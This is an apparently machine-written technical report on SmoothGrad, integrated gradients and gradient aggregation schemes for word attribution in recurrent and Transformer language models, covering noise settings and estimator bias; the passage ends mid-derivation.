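# SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for recurrent and Transformer language models: when averaging over noise helps

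## Gradients as measures of word importance in language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. An attribution, or word-importance score, measures how much one word contributed to one prediction. Researchers often compute attributions from the gradient of the prediction, which measures how the model's output responds to a tiny change in its input. Two methods from 2017 replace the single gradient with an average. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with random noise added, and integrated gradients averages them along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

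### How an early word reaches the prediction

Given the opening "A sketch of lights", a model has to choose between "doesn't" and "don't". The subject is the singular "sketch", but the plural "lights" is closer to the verb. The model first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Many models split rare words into pieces called tokens, each with its own embedding. The network then turns the embeddings into a hidden state, a vector at the last position. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) write out the remaining steps for current large models in *Jacobian Scopes*. A matrix converts the hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary word, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

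Architectures differ in how information about "sketch" reaches the last position. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads from left to right and updates an internal memory at every word. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory is kept and how much new information is added. The network computes these gates from the current word and its own previous state. Information about "sketch" has to last through the updates at "of" and "lights", and in a long document it may have to last through several hundred updates.

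The quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN) keeps the left-to-right memory but moves most of the computation out of it. Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, designed it for speed. A convolution, which is a filter that slides over a few neighbouring words, computes a candidate vector zₜ and the gates for all positions at once. A simple recurrent step then combines them:

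cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) ⊙ zₜ

Here cₜ is the memory at word t, fₜ is the forget gate and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An output gate then scales cₜ to give the layer's output. Unlike an LSTM, the QRNN has no matrix that mixes the old memory into the new gates. Unrolling the formula shows that, within one layer, an early word's candidate reaches a later word multiplied by the forget gates of all the words in between. If those gates all equal 0.9, about 35 per cent of the candidate remains after ten more words.

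At each layer, a Transformer's self-attention forms a weighted mix of vectors from the current and earlier positions, rather than keeping a running memory. The weights depend on how well the positions match. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses this form for the attention output at the last position, where "sketch" can influence the prediction in one step at any distance. Some recent models restrict this direct influence. Liu and colleagues note that Gemma-3, for example, has five layers of local attention for every layer of global attention.

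The Transformer has since replaced the other two in most large language models. Those two still matter to the evidence because Ding and Koehn (2021) tested SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on all three in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, and because gradients pass backwards through the same connections that carried information forwards.

### The vanilla gradient

Let S(x) be the model's score for the word it predicted, given the input embeddings x. Close to the actual input x₀, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a straight-line formula:

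S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀) · (x − x₀)

The gradient ∇S(x₀) contains one derivative for every number in the input. The derivatives for one word's embedding form that word's vanilla gradient. If they are large, a small change to the embedding in at least one direction changes the score a lot.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, brought the idea from image classification to language. They trained three recurrent models to judge sentiment, and for "I hate the movie" the gradients of all three were large at "hate". Words are discrete, so a word can't change slightly the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. The derivative is therefore taken with respect to the word's embedding, a vector that can change by small amounts.

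Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, give a more formal reason for the same choice. They treat the table look-up as multiplying the embedding table by a vector that is 1 at the input word and 0 elsewhere. A 0 in this vector means only that some other word is absent, whereas a black pixel, also 0, can carry information about an image. They therefore keep only the derivative at the 1 and use the chain rule to compute it through the word's embedding. However, a slightly shifted embedding usually corresponds to no word, so the gradient describes the model's behaviour around inputs that don't occur in ordinary use.

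The vanilla gradient for each word is a vector, with 60 entries in the sentiment models of Li and colleagues, so an aggregation scheme must reduce it to a single importance score. A vector norm gives the size of the gradient but no sign, while gradient·input, the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding, gives a signed score.

Gradients are appealing partly because they are quick to compute. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all input words in one backward pass. Liu and colleagues timed that pass at 0.027 seconds for one example on a small workstation graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Erasure, the obvious alternative, deletes or blanks one word at a time and records the change in the output. It measures this change directly, whereas the gradient only estimates it, but it needs a separate run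 for each word. Bastings and Filippova (2020) also point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, which can itself shift the prediction.

Attention weights require even less extra computation, since the model computes them anyway. Bastings and Filippova object that these weights describe a single point in the computation, where each position may already contain information from its neighbours, whereas a gradient covers the whole path from embedding to output. Ding and colleagues also object that a translation model computes its attention over the source sentence before it selects an output word, so the weights, unlike gradients, don't depend on which word it then produces.

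### Which score to differentiate

The output S can be the predicted word's probability, log-probability, or logit. Ding and colleagues differentiate the probability. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) use the log-probability in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, and the simplest method in *Jacobian Scopes* uses the logit.

Probability and log-probability rank the words of one input identically, because their gradients differ only by a common factor, the probability itself. The logit can rank them differently, since it leaves the competing words out of account. Write ℓ(w) for the logit of word w and p(v) for the probability of any vocabulary word v. Differentiating the softmax gives

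∇ log p(w) = Σᵥ p(v) [∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(v)]

The gradient of the log-probability is an average of comparisons between the predicted word and every word in the vocabulary, with more probable words weighted more heavily. In the example, some comparisons concern number ("doesn't" against "don't"), and others concern tense or the difference between a verb and a preposition. A single score per input word combines all of these comparisons.

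A contrastive explanation addresses why a model predicted one word rather than another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, subtract the logit of an alternative word, which they call the foil, from the logit of the predicted word and differentiate the result. For "A sketch of lights", the target becomes ℓ("doesn't") − ℓ("don't"). Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that some verb should follow, cancels out, which leaves the evidence about grammatical number.

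They tested the idea on two Transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs that includes the sketch sentence. They used grammatical rules to identify the input word that should decide each case. Contrastive scores agreed with those words better overall than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. For most of the methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. A gradient method can thus look poor on an agreement test partly because its target mixes agreement with everything else that affects the prediction, a problem that averaging does not fix.

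Ding and Koehn addressed the same difficulty by replacing the model's last layer with a small classifier that predicts only a grammatical tag, such as singular or plural, and differentiating the tag's score. Liu and colleagues dropped the target word altogether. Two of their methods differentiate quantities that describe the whole probability distribution or the model's confidence, which suits translation, where several next words may be equally good. Any comparison between a plain and an averaged gradient therefore has to use the same target for both, or the effect of the target will be mistaken for an effect of averaging.

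### Two faults of a single gradient

The Taylor formula holds only near the input, and a language model is far from linear. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) criticised gradient scores for relying on too strong an assumption, that the decision score is a linear combination of the input features. Two kinds of non-linearity matter most for averaging.

Gradients can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. For example, the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line x, which has a slope of 1, but its own slope varies between −9 and 11. A derivative at one point could have either sign and would be almost useless for judging the general trend. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found similar behaviour in an image classifier. They moved in a straight line between two images that a person could not tell apart. The network classified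 every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Ordinary training does not force the slopes of such networks to vary smoothly.

Averaging over a small neighbourhood cancels such swings. Smilkov and colleagues offered this as a conjecture with some supporting evidence, and acknowledged that a noisy map might accurately show that a network relies on scattered pixels. Their evidence comes from images, so it does not settle how rough a language model's gradients are in embedding space.

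Saturation occurs when a feature matters but its local gradient is near zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues found a comparable failure with a real sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradients of their simplest recurrent model were concentrated on the second clause and gave the first almost no weight. Yet the model correctly classified the sentence as very negative and classified the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used "I hate the movie". They blamed strong non-linearity in general, so this may not be saturation in the strict sense, but the symptom is the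 same. For current models, Pramanik and colleagues show mathematically that the log-probability of the next word can have a zero derivative in some direction and still change when the input moves a finite distance that way. This proves that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

The softmax adds a milder form of saturation. If a model gives "doesn't" a probability of 0.999, the other candidates together have a weight of only 0.001 in the formula above, and the gradient of the log-probability shrinks for every input word. When nearly all of that remainder belongs to one candidate, the scores shrink by about the same factor and keep their ranking. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can reduce one word's gradient to almost zero while leaving another's intact.

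Ding and colleagues adopted SmoothGrad as a remedy for both faults. It can work against saturation only if the noise moves the input to a region where the function is not flat. In the one-variable example, the function is flat from the input at x = 2 down to x = 1, where the slope begins. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the same scale as x, practically never moves the input that far, so the average gradient stays at zero. Averaging the gradient along the path from 0 to 2 captures the effect because half of the path lies on the slope, but the result depends on where the path starts.

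### What makes one score better than another

Judging whether a change in the scores is an improvement requires a standard. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how well the scores match what people expect the important words to be. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model used to make its prediction.

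The two can differ even in "A sketch of lights". Suppose that a model has learned a shortcut and chooses "doesn't" because the text opens with "A", an article that goes only with singular nouns. Scores that single out "A" would then be correct but look like a mistake, because "sketch" is the word that determines the verb in English grammar, and scores that single it out would misdescribe the model.

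Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the scores. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the top-scoring words to see whether the prediction gets worse, or checking that the scores stay the same under changes that should not affect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful in every case, and would rather measure how faithful it is for a given model and task.

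Averaging gradients also takes more computation. The vanilla gradient needs one evaluation, whereas Ding and Koehn used 30 noisy copies of each input for SmoothGrad and 100 steps along the path for integrated gradients. This report examines when averaging gives better word scores.

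## Combining an embedding gradient into one score per word

Two aggregation schemes, which Ding and Koehn call composition schemes, can rank the same words in opposite orders for the same model, input and gradient. The benefit of smoothing also depends on the scheme.

### Vector norms

Write g for a word's gradient, x for its embedding, gⱼ and xⱼ for their entries, and d for the number of entries. The common vector norms are:

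- mean absolute value: (1/d) Σⱼ |gⱼ|
- L1 norm: Σⱼ |gⱼ|
- L2 norm: √(Σⱼ gⱼ²)
- sum of squares: Σⱼ gⱼ²

These four formulas produce only two different rankings. The mean absolute value is the L1 norm divided by d, which is the same for every word, and the sum of squares is the L2 norm squared. The L2 norm gives more weight to a few large entries than the L1 norm does. For example, the gradient (3, 0) has a larger L2 norm than (2, 2), 3 versus about 2.8, but a smaller L1 norm, 3 versus 4.

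Li and colleagues used the mean absolute value in their work on sentiment. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists later studies that used the L2 norm, and one that used the plain mean, (1/d) Σⱼ gⱼ. The plain mean keeps a sign, but it measures the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, which has no particular meaning for the word.

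The L2 norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the embedding is free to move in any direction. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when each entry can move by up to the same small amount. Neither formula contains the word's embedding x.

### Gradient·input

Gradient·input does contain it:

g · x = Σⱼ gⱼxⱼ

Bastings and Filippova trace this score to work by Misha Denil and colleagues on extracting the most important sentences from documents. Ding and colleagues derived it from their view of the embedding look-up as a multiplication. Let z be the vector that is 1 only at the word present, and W the embedding table, with one row Wᵥ for each vocabulary word v. Then:

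xⱼ = Σᵥ zᵥWᵥⱼ

If the word present is s, only zₛ equals 1, so x is the row Wₛ. The chain rule gives the derivative of the score S with respect to any entry of z:

∂S/∂zᵥ = Σⱼ (∂S/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂zᵥ) = Σⱼ gⱼWᵥⱼ = g · Wᵥ

This produces one derivative for every word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them absent from the sentence. Keeping only the entry for the word that is present leaves

∂S/∂zₛ = g · Wₛ = g · x

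Software looks up the row instead of multiplying by z, then computes g by backpropagation and takes the dot product. When a word occurs twice in a sentence, the program needs a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence, because otherwise the two gradients are added together.

Ding and colleagues considered this route more principled than taking the mean absolute value. It does show that gradient·input is the derivative of a well-defined quantity. However, zₛ can only be 0 or 1, while the derivative describes tiny changes around 1. Anyone who treats the result as the word's contribution is extending a straight line all the way from 1 to 0, where the word's embedding becomes a vector of zeros:

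S(with x) − S(with 0 in place of x) ≈ g · x

Gradient·input is therefore a linear estimate of the effect of erasing the word by zeroing its embedding. It can suffer from both problems of a single gradient, rapid fluctuation and saturation. It also treats the zero vector as the absence of a word, which a trained model may not do.

### A two-word example

Suppose that embeddings have two entries and that a toy model scores how positive a two-word phrase is:

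S = a₁ − 4a₂ + b₁ + b₂

Here (a₁, a₂) is the first word's embedding and (b₁, b₂) is the second's. For any two words, the gradient is (1, −4) with respect to the first embedding and (1, 1) with respect to the second.

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient·input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" (first word) | (2, 0.5) | (1, −4) | 5 | 4.12 | 0 |
| "good" (second word) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 3 |
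| "not" (in place of "very") | (2, 1.5) | (1, −4) | 5 | 4.12 | −4 |

The phrase "very good" scores 3. Both norms rank "very" above "good", while gradient·input ranks "good" first and gives "very" a score of 0. The model is linear, so neither score contains approximation error. Zeroing "very" leaves the total at 3 and zeroing "good" reduces it to 0, as gradient·input indicates. But replacing "very" with "not" lowers the total from 3 to −1, so the norms also correctly indicate that changing the first word could matter a great deal.

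The disagreement comes from two meanings of importance. A norm measures sensitivity, which is how much a change to the word's embedding would change the output. Gradient·input estimates contribution, which is how much the word itself pushed the output up or down. Bastings and Filippova draw the same distinction but reserve the term "saliency" for contribution. Sensitivity is the right measure for finding the word whose replacement would most disturb a prediction, while contribution is usually better for explaining why the model made the prediction.

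### Evidence against a prediction

In "not good", "not" still gets the highest score under both norms, but the score doesn't show that the word counts against a positive verdict. Ding and colleagues call this a lack of polarity and offer it as the main reason the mean absolute value did poorly at word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to the source words it translates.

In an example from Ding and colleagues, a convolutional translation model is given a sentence containing the German word "nur" ("only"). The human reference translation leaves the word out, but the mean absolute value gave "nur" high scores for several English words, including "should". Gradient·input gave it only negative or small positive scores, with a strongly negative one for "should". Ding and colleagues applied SmoothGrad with the same settings to both methods, so smoothing doesn't account for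 the difference. They concluded that an alignment should firmly avoid linking "nur" to "should".

That conclusion suits alignment, because people link two words only when one translates the other, but it doesn't make the norm wrong. If "nur" really lowered the probability of "should", it did influence the model, and Ding and colleagues accept that an unsigned measure of influence is good enough for error analysis. The example also doesn't independently confirm the negative sign, as deleting "nur" and rerunning the model might have done.

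### When the sign misleads

Gradient·input is the product of the gradient's length, the embedding's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. For a given gradient, doubling an embedding's length without changing its direction doubles the word's score.

The score also depends on where the embedding space has its origin. In the toy model, suppose an engineer adds (0, 1) to every embedding and makes the model subtract it before doing anything else. The predictions, gradients and gradient norms all stay the same. But the embedding of "very" becomes (2, 1.5) and its gradient·input falls from 0 to −4, so the word now appears to count heavily against the phrase. The gradient·input of "good" rises from 3 to 4.

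The norm of a gradient depends on another arbitrary choice, the scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding and having the model halve it again halves every gradient but doesn't change gradient·input. Rescaling only some entries of each embedding in this way can also change how the norm ranks the words.

An unreliable gradient does more damage to a signed score than to an unsigned one. With the function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), for example, gradient·input near x = 1 can be strongly negative even though the output rises by about 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The absolute slope is just as poor a guide to the size of the effect, but it can't make strong support look like strong opposition. In a real embedding, gradient·input adds hundreds of positive and negative terms that largely cancel, so modest errors in the gradient can flip the sign of the sum.

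Critics have also suspected that multiplying by the input makes a score reflect the input more than the model, since the multiplier doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this with integrated gradients, which also ends in such a multiplication. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the scores before and after. In an image classifier, the multiplied scores still showed the structure of the picture after the weights were randomized. In a sentiment classifier built on the Transformer BERT, the scores stopped resembling the originals with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to summing positive and negative terms over the embedding. The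 concern is therefore weaker for text, although they still advise users to compute the scores with and without the multiplier and compare them.

### Comparisons on text classifiers without smoothing

Several studies have compared the schemes on classifiers, using a single gradient at the real input. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT to predict the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of tweets, and whether one sentence follows from another.

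One way to score a word is to multiply its gradient g by its embedding x entry by entry, then either average the products or take their L2 norm. The average is g · x divided by the embedding dimension d, so it ranks words exactly as gradient·input does. The L2 norm, √(Σⱼ (gⱼxⱼ)²), has no sign. Both scores use the same gradients and embeddings, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting positive and negative entries cancel.

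The unsigned version did better in all nine combinations of model and task. With BERT on the sentence-pair task, it scored 0.796 against the signed version's 0.364, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was smallest for the convolutional network on tweets, at 0.636 against 0.613. With BERT on film reviews, the signed version did worse than random scores, at 0.432 against 0.517. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words. But dividing by a constant can't change the words' ranking, so the more likely cause is that positive and negative values cancel. Each figure is the mean of five measures, including agreement with human annotators and the loss of performance when the top words are masked, so it mixes plausibility with faithfulness.

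Bastings and colleagues built a cleaner test of faithfulness by adding artificial tokens to film reviews and online comments and making the label depend on them. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, the token counted only if another special token was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on this data reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy on texts with the planted tokens, while models trained on the original data got 50 per cent, which is chance. The first group therefore relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank those tokens at the top. Precision here is the share of the top one or two places that planted tokens occupied, and the ranges cover three datasets.

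| Model and scheme | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient·input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient·input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

On BERT, the norm did much better than gradient·input in every case. On the LSTM, gradient·input did better in seven of the nine cases, tied in one, and did worse on the token-in-context shortcut in long film reviews. The L1 norm gave almost the same results as the L2 norm. The plain mean had a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT, and Bastings and colleagues blame it for the very poor results of an earlier study that used it to look for planted tokens.

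They suggest that the norm may work well on BERT because the model's residual connections, which carry each layer's input around the layer unchanged, make the gradients less noisy. That can't be the whole explanation, since less noisy gradients should also have helped gradient·input. The figures also come from a single training run of each model, on English texts with two possible labels.

The two studies disagree about the LSTM. Atanasova and colleagues found the unsigned score far better than the signed one, with 0.820 against 0.432 on the sentence-pair task. They took the norm of the products rather than of the gradient and used different criteria, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show that recurrent models don't always need a signed score. Results outside classification are also mixed. In translation without smoothing, Ding and colleagues got better alignments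 from gradient·input on a convolutional model and from the mean absolute value on an LSTM and a Transformer. Ding and Koehn found norms much worse in preliminary tests on language models and used gradient·input in all their main experiments.

A later comparison, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024), separates the effect of the sign from that of the multiplication. It tests RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, at 125 million and 355 million parameters. The researchers first trained the models on partly masked texts so that they could handle masked input. They then masked the top-scoring tenth of the words, recomputed the scores, and repeated the process. At the end, they measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking. On the resulting scale, 0 equals random masking and 100 is the theoretical best for an unsigned method.

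On short film reviews, the smaller model gave 40.4 for the L2 norm, 23.5 for the absolute value of gradient·input and −12.2 for signed gradient·input. Dropping the sign therefore made a worse-than-chance method moderately useful. The L2 norm here differs slightly from the usual one because it includes the derivatives for all vocabulary words, g · Wᵥ, even those that Ding and colleagues discard.

With integrated gradients, the signed version did better on the same test, scoring 105.6 to 45.3. Signed scores can exceed 100 because masking only the words that support a label can make the model choose the opposite one. Keeping the sign hurt with a single gradient but helped with an average of 20, which suggests that the problem was the local gradient rather than the use of a sign.

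## How to run SmoothGrad on a sequence model

On text, SmoothGrad adds its random noise to the word embeddings, because the words themselves can't change by small amounts.

### The procedure

Take a text of T words whose embeddings have d entries each.

1. Run the model on the unchanged text and fix the score S to explain, such as the log-probability of the word it predicts.
2. Look up the embedding of every input word. Together the embeddings form x, a table of T × d numbers.
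3. Draw a table ε of the same size, with every entry an independent sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Add it to x.
4. Run the model forward on x + ε and backpropagate from S to get one gradient vector per word.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise until each word has n gradients.
6. Average each word's n gradients entry by entry: ḡ = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ).
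7. Aggregate ḡ into one score per word, for example with the dot product ḡ · x.

Step 1 fixes the target word because noise can change which word is most probable. If the program instead differentiated the output for the most probable word in each noisy sample, it could average explanations of different predictions.

SmoothGrad can rank the words differently depending on whether it averages gradients of the probability p or of log p. The choice doesn't affect the ranking for a single gradient, because the two gradients differ only by a factor of p. But p varies between noisy copies, so averaging the gradient of p gives little weight to copies in which the noise has destroyed the prediction, while averaging the gradient of log p counts every copy equally. InterpretDL, a software toolkit with a text version of SmoothGrad, offers the probability, the logit and the loss, and uses the probability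 by default.

Ding and colleagues added noise to the embeddings, which they described as their own small change to SmoothGrad. They wanted more randomness for each word. The alternative was to add noise to the vector z, which is 1 at the word present and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a noisy z by the embedding table adds a random mixture of all the vocabulary's embeddings to the word, so the noise is strongest in the directions along which embeddings vary most, whereas noise added directly to the embedding is equally strong in every direction. In their code, *meerkat*, by shuoyangd, a hook on each word's embedding records the gradient during backpropagation, and a later step turns the recorded gradients into scores.

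Each noisy copy needs its own forward and backward pass. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, 30 copies would take about 2.9 seconds if run one after another, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a vanilla gradient. The copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with enough memory can process many of them at once.

### Noise settings for images and text

Smilkov and colleagues expressed the noise level as a fraction of the input range, σ/(x_max − x_min), where x_max and x_min are the largest and smallest pixel values. With Inception v3, an image classifier, they found that 10 to 20 per cent noise gave a good balance between sharpening the map and preserving the structure of the original picture, although the best level depended on the picture. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth, so they chose these settings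 for how plausible the maps looked, and the settings may not give faithful scores.

For translation models, Ding and colleagues used σ = 0.15 and n = 30. They chose these values using a Transformer and 30 sentences from the German–English test set, then applied them unchanged to the other architectures and language pairs. They described 0.15 as the value recommended in the original SmoothGrad paper and reduced the sample size for speed. However, the original recommendation is a fraction of the input range, whereas the σ Ding and colleagues report is the standard deviation of the noise itself.

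Suppose, as a realistic example, that embeddings have 512 entries and a length of 1, so a typical entry is about 0.044 in size, and that the entries range from −0.2 to 0.2. Setting σ to 15% of that range gives 0.06. A σ of 0.15 is 2.5 times as large, and more than three times the size of a typical entry. Many Transformers also multiply each embedding by √d, about 23 here, before the first layer, so the same σ is much weaker relative to the embedding if a program adds the noise after that step.

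Ding and Koehn kept 30 samples for their language models but set the variance σ² to 0.15 times the L2 norm of the word embedding matrix, and checked the choice on a small held-out set. The L2 norm of a matrix can mean either the square root of the sum of its squared entries or the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which is often far smaller. In the made-up case with 10,000 words, the first definition gives a norm of 100, a variance of 15 and a σ of about 3.9, nearly 90 times the size of a typical entry. Noise that strong would probably overwhelm the word embeddings, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the σ that the code produces.

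The 2021 rule also makes the variance, a squared quantity, proportional to the embedding norm, which isn't squared. If an engineer doubles every embedding, the norm doubles but σ rises only by a factor of √2, so the noise becomes weaker relative to the embeddings. The value 0.15 is a fraction of the pixel range in one paper's recommendation, a standard deviation in another's experiment, and a multiplier for the variance in a third. InterpretDL's defaults are a noise amount of 0.1 and 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that studies should report the distribution of their perturbations as one of the assumptions behind the scores. For SmoothGrad on text, that means reporting σ alongside the typical size of an embedding entry.

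### What the average estimates

Define a blurred version of the score, in which the value at each point is a weighted average of the original values around it:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

Here E denotes the average over all possible noise. The derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives, so

∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side by sampling, so it estimates the exact gradient of a blurred model. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive this from mollification, a standard way of smoothing a rough function by blending it with a smooth one. They state that the estimate is unbiased (right on average) for any n and converges to the blurred gradient as n grows. Increasing n makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the original model's gradient, because the noise level σ determines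 which gradient SmoothGrad estimates.

The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), whose slope swings between −9 and 11 around a trend of 1, shows the effect. Gaussian blurring leaves the trend alone and shrinks the swings, so the slope becomes

1 + 10 e^(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x)

With σ = 0.001 it still varies between about −5 and 7. With σ = 0.003 it stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

Averaging absolute values removes this benefit because positive and negative swings no longer cancel. For the same function at σ = 0.003, the average absolute slope is about 6.4, more than six times the trend. Extra samples make this estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the trend. The average absolute slope measures how steep the function typically is nearby, which can be useful, but it isn't the gradient of the blurred model.

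Smilkov and colleagues averaged the signed gradients and considered taking absolute values when they turned the average into an image. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, and suggested that the sign depends on context, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, a positive gradient indicated evidence for the class.

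Zhou and colleagues also fit a related method, NoiseGrad, into the same framework. It multiplies the model's weights by random numbers close to 1 and leaves the input unchanged. On text, this would keep every sentence intact, but the average would describe a set of slightly perturbed models instead of the original.

If one sampled score has a standard deviation s, the average of n independent samples has a standard error of s/√n. Going from 30 samples to 50 reduces this error by about 23 per cent, and halving it takes 120 samples. A program can estimate s from the samples it has already drawn. When two words' scores differ by less than the error, their order may change from run to run. The instructions for *meerkat* say to expect only roughly the same numbers on a rerun, and shuoyangd attributes the difference to SmoothGrad's randomness.

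### Averaging before or after aggregation

Suppose that a word has the embedding (1, 2) and that three noisy copies of the text give it the gradients below.

| Sample | Gradient | Dot product with (1, 2) | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.6) | −0.3 | 1.08 |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.85 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Mean of the column | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.89 |

The mean gradient is (0.4, 0.2), and its dot product with the embedding is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Averaging the three separate dot products also gives 0.8. The order makes no difference because the dot product with a fixed vector is linear.

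The norm isn't linear, so the score can depend on whether the norm is taken before or after averaging. The mean gradient has a norm of √(0.16 + 0.04) ≈ 0.45, about half the mean of the three norms, 0.89. Norms can't cancel each other as gradients can, so their mean is always at least as large as the norm of the mean gradient. The order can also change how words rank. If a second word has the gradient (0.6, 0) in all three samples, it scores 0.6 either way, so it ranks above the first word if the gradients are averaged first and below it if the norms are computed first.

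Published descriptions differ on whether to average the gradients before or after converting them to scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, describe SmoothGrad for text as averaging the gradients and then summing the squares. Ding and colleagues, and later Ding and Koehn, describe it as averaging the samples' scores. With gradient·input and a fixed embedding, the two methods give the same result. With the mean absolute value, which Ding and colleagues also smoothed, the second description, taken literally, would average gradient sizes and so prevent the cancellation that SmoothGrad relies on.

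Even when averaging comes first, a norm retains some of the sampling error. Let μ be the true mean gradient and write the average of n samples as ḡ = μ + e, where e is the error. Expanding the square gives

‖ḡ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ · e + ‖e‖²

The error averages zero, so the middle term disappears on average. Let V be the total variance, meaning the variances of all the entries of a single sampled gradient added together. Averaging n independent samples divides every variance by n, so the average of ‖e‖² is V/n. Therefore

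E‖ḡ‖² = ‖μ‖² + V/n

When a word's gradients vary widely across noise samples, the squared norm of their average is too high, and the excess shrinks only as the number of samples grows. If the norms are squared before averaging, the expected result is ‖μ‖² + V, where μ is the mean gradient and V is the total variance of the gradients, so adding samples doesn't reduce the excess.

In the example, the squared distances of the three gradients from their mean are 0.89, 0.85 and 0.08. Dividing their sum by n − 1 = 2 gives an estimate of 0.91 for V, and dividing that by n = 3 gives an expected excess of about 0.30. The observed squared norm is only 0.20, so three samples are too few to show that the true mean gradient differs from zero. With 30 samples and the same spread, the excess would be 0.03, and most of a squared norm of 0.20 would remain after subtracting it. Subtracting the estimate of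 V/n removes the bias on average, but it can leave a small negative number, as it does with the three samples here.

The signed score has no such bias, since its error averages zero, but it is still uncertain. The three dot products have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.95, which gives a standard error of 0.55. At n = 30, the standard error would be 0.17.

### Multiplying by the clean or the noisy embedding

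Gradient·input leaves one more choice open. The gradient comes from the noisy input x + ε, and a program can multiply it by the clean embedding x or by the noisy one. The noisy form adds a term to each sample:

∇S(x + ε) · (x + ε) = ∇S(x + ε) · x + ∇S(x + ε) · ε

The gradient and x here refer to one word's embedding, although the noise still affects the whole text. The extra term doesn't average to zero, because the gradient at the noisy point depends on the noise. Its average follows from a property of the Gaussian density φ with standard deviation σ. For a single entry, φ′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) φ(ε), so ε φ(ε) = −σ² φ′(ε). Integrating by parts then gives, for any well-behaved function h,

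E[ε h(ε)] = σ² E[h′(ε)]

Let h be the derivative of the score with respect to entry j, evaluated at the noisy point. Then h′ is the second derivative with respect to that entry. Adding up all the entries of the word's embedding gives

E[∇S(x + ε) · ε] = σ² E[ΔS(x + ε)]

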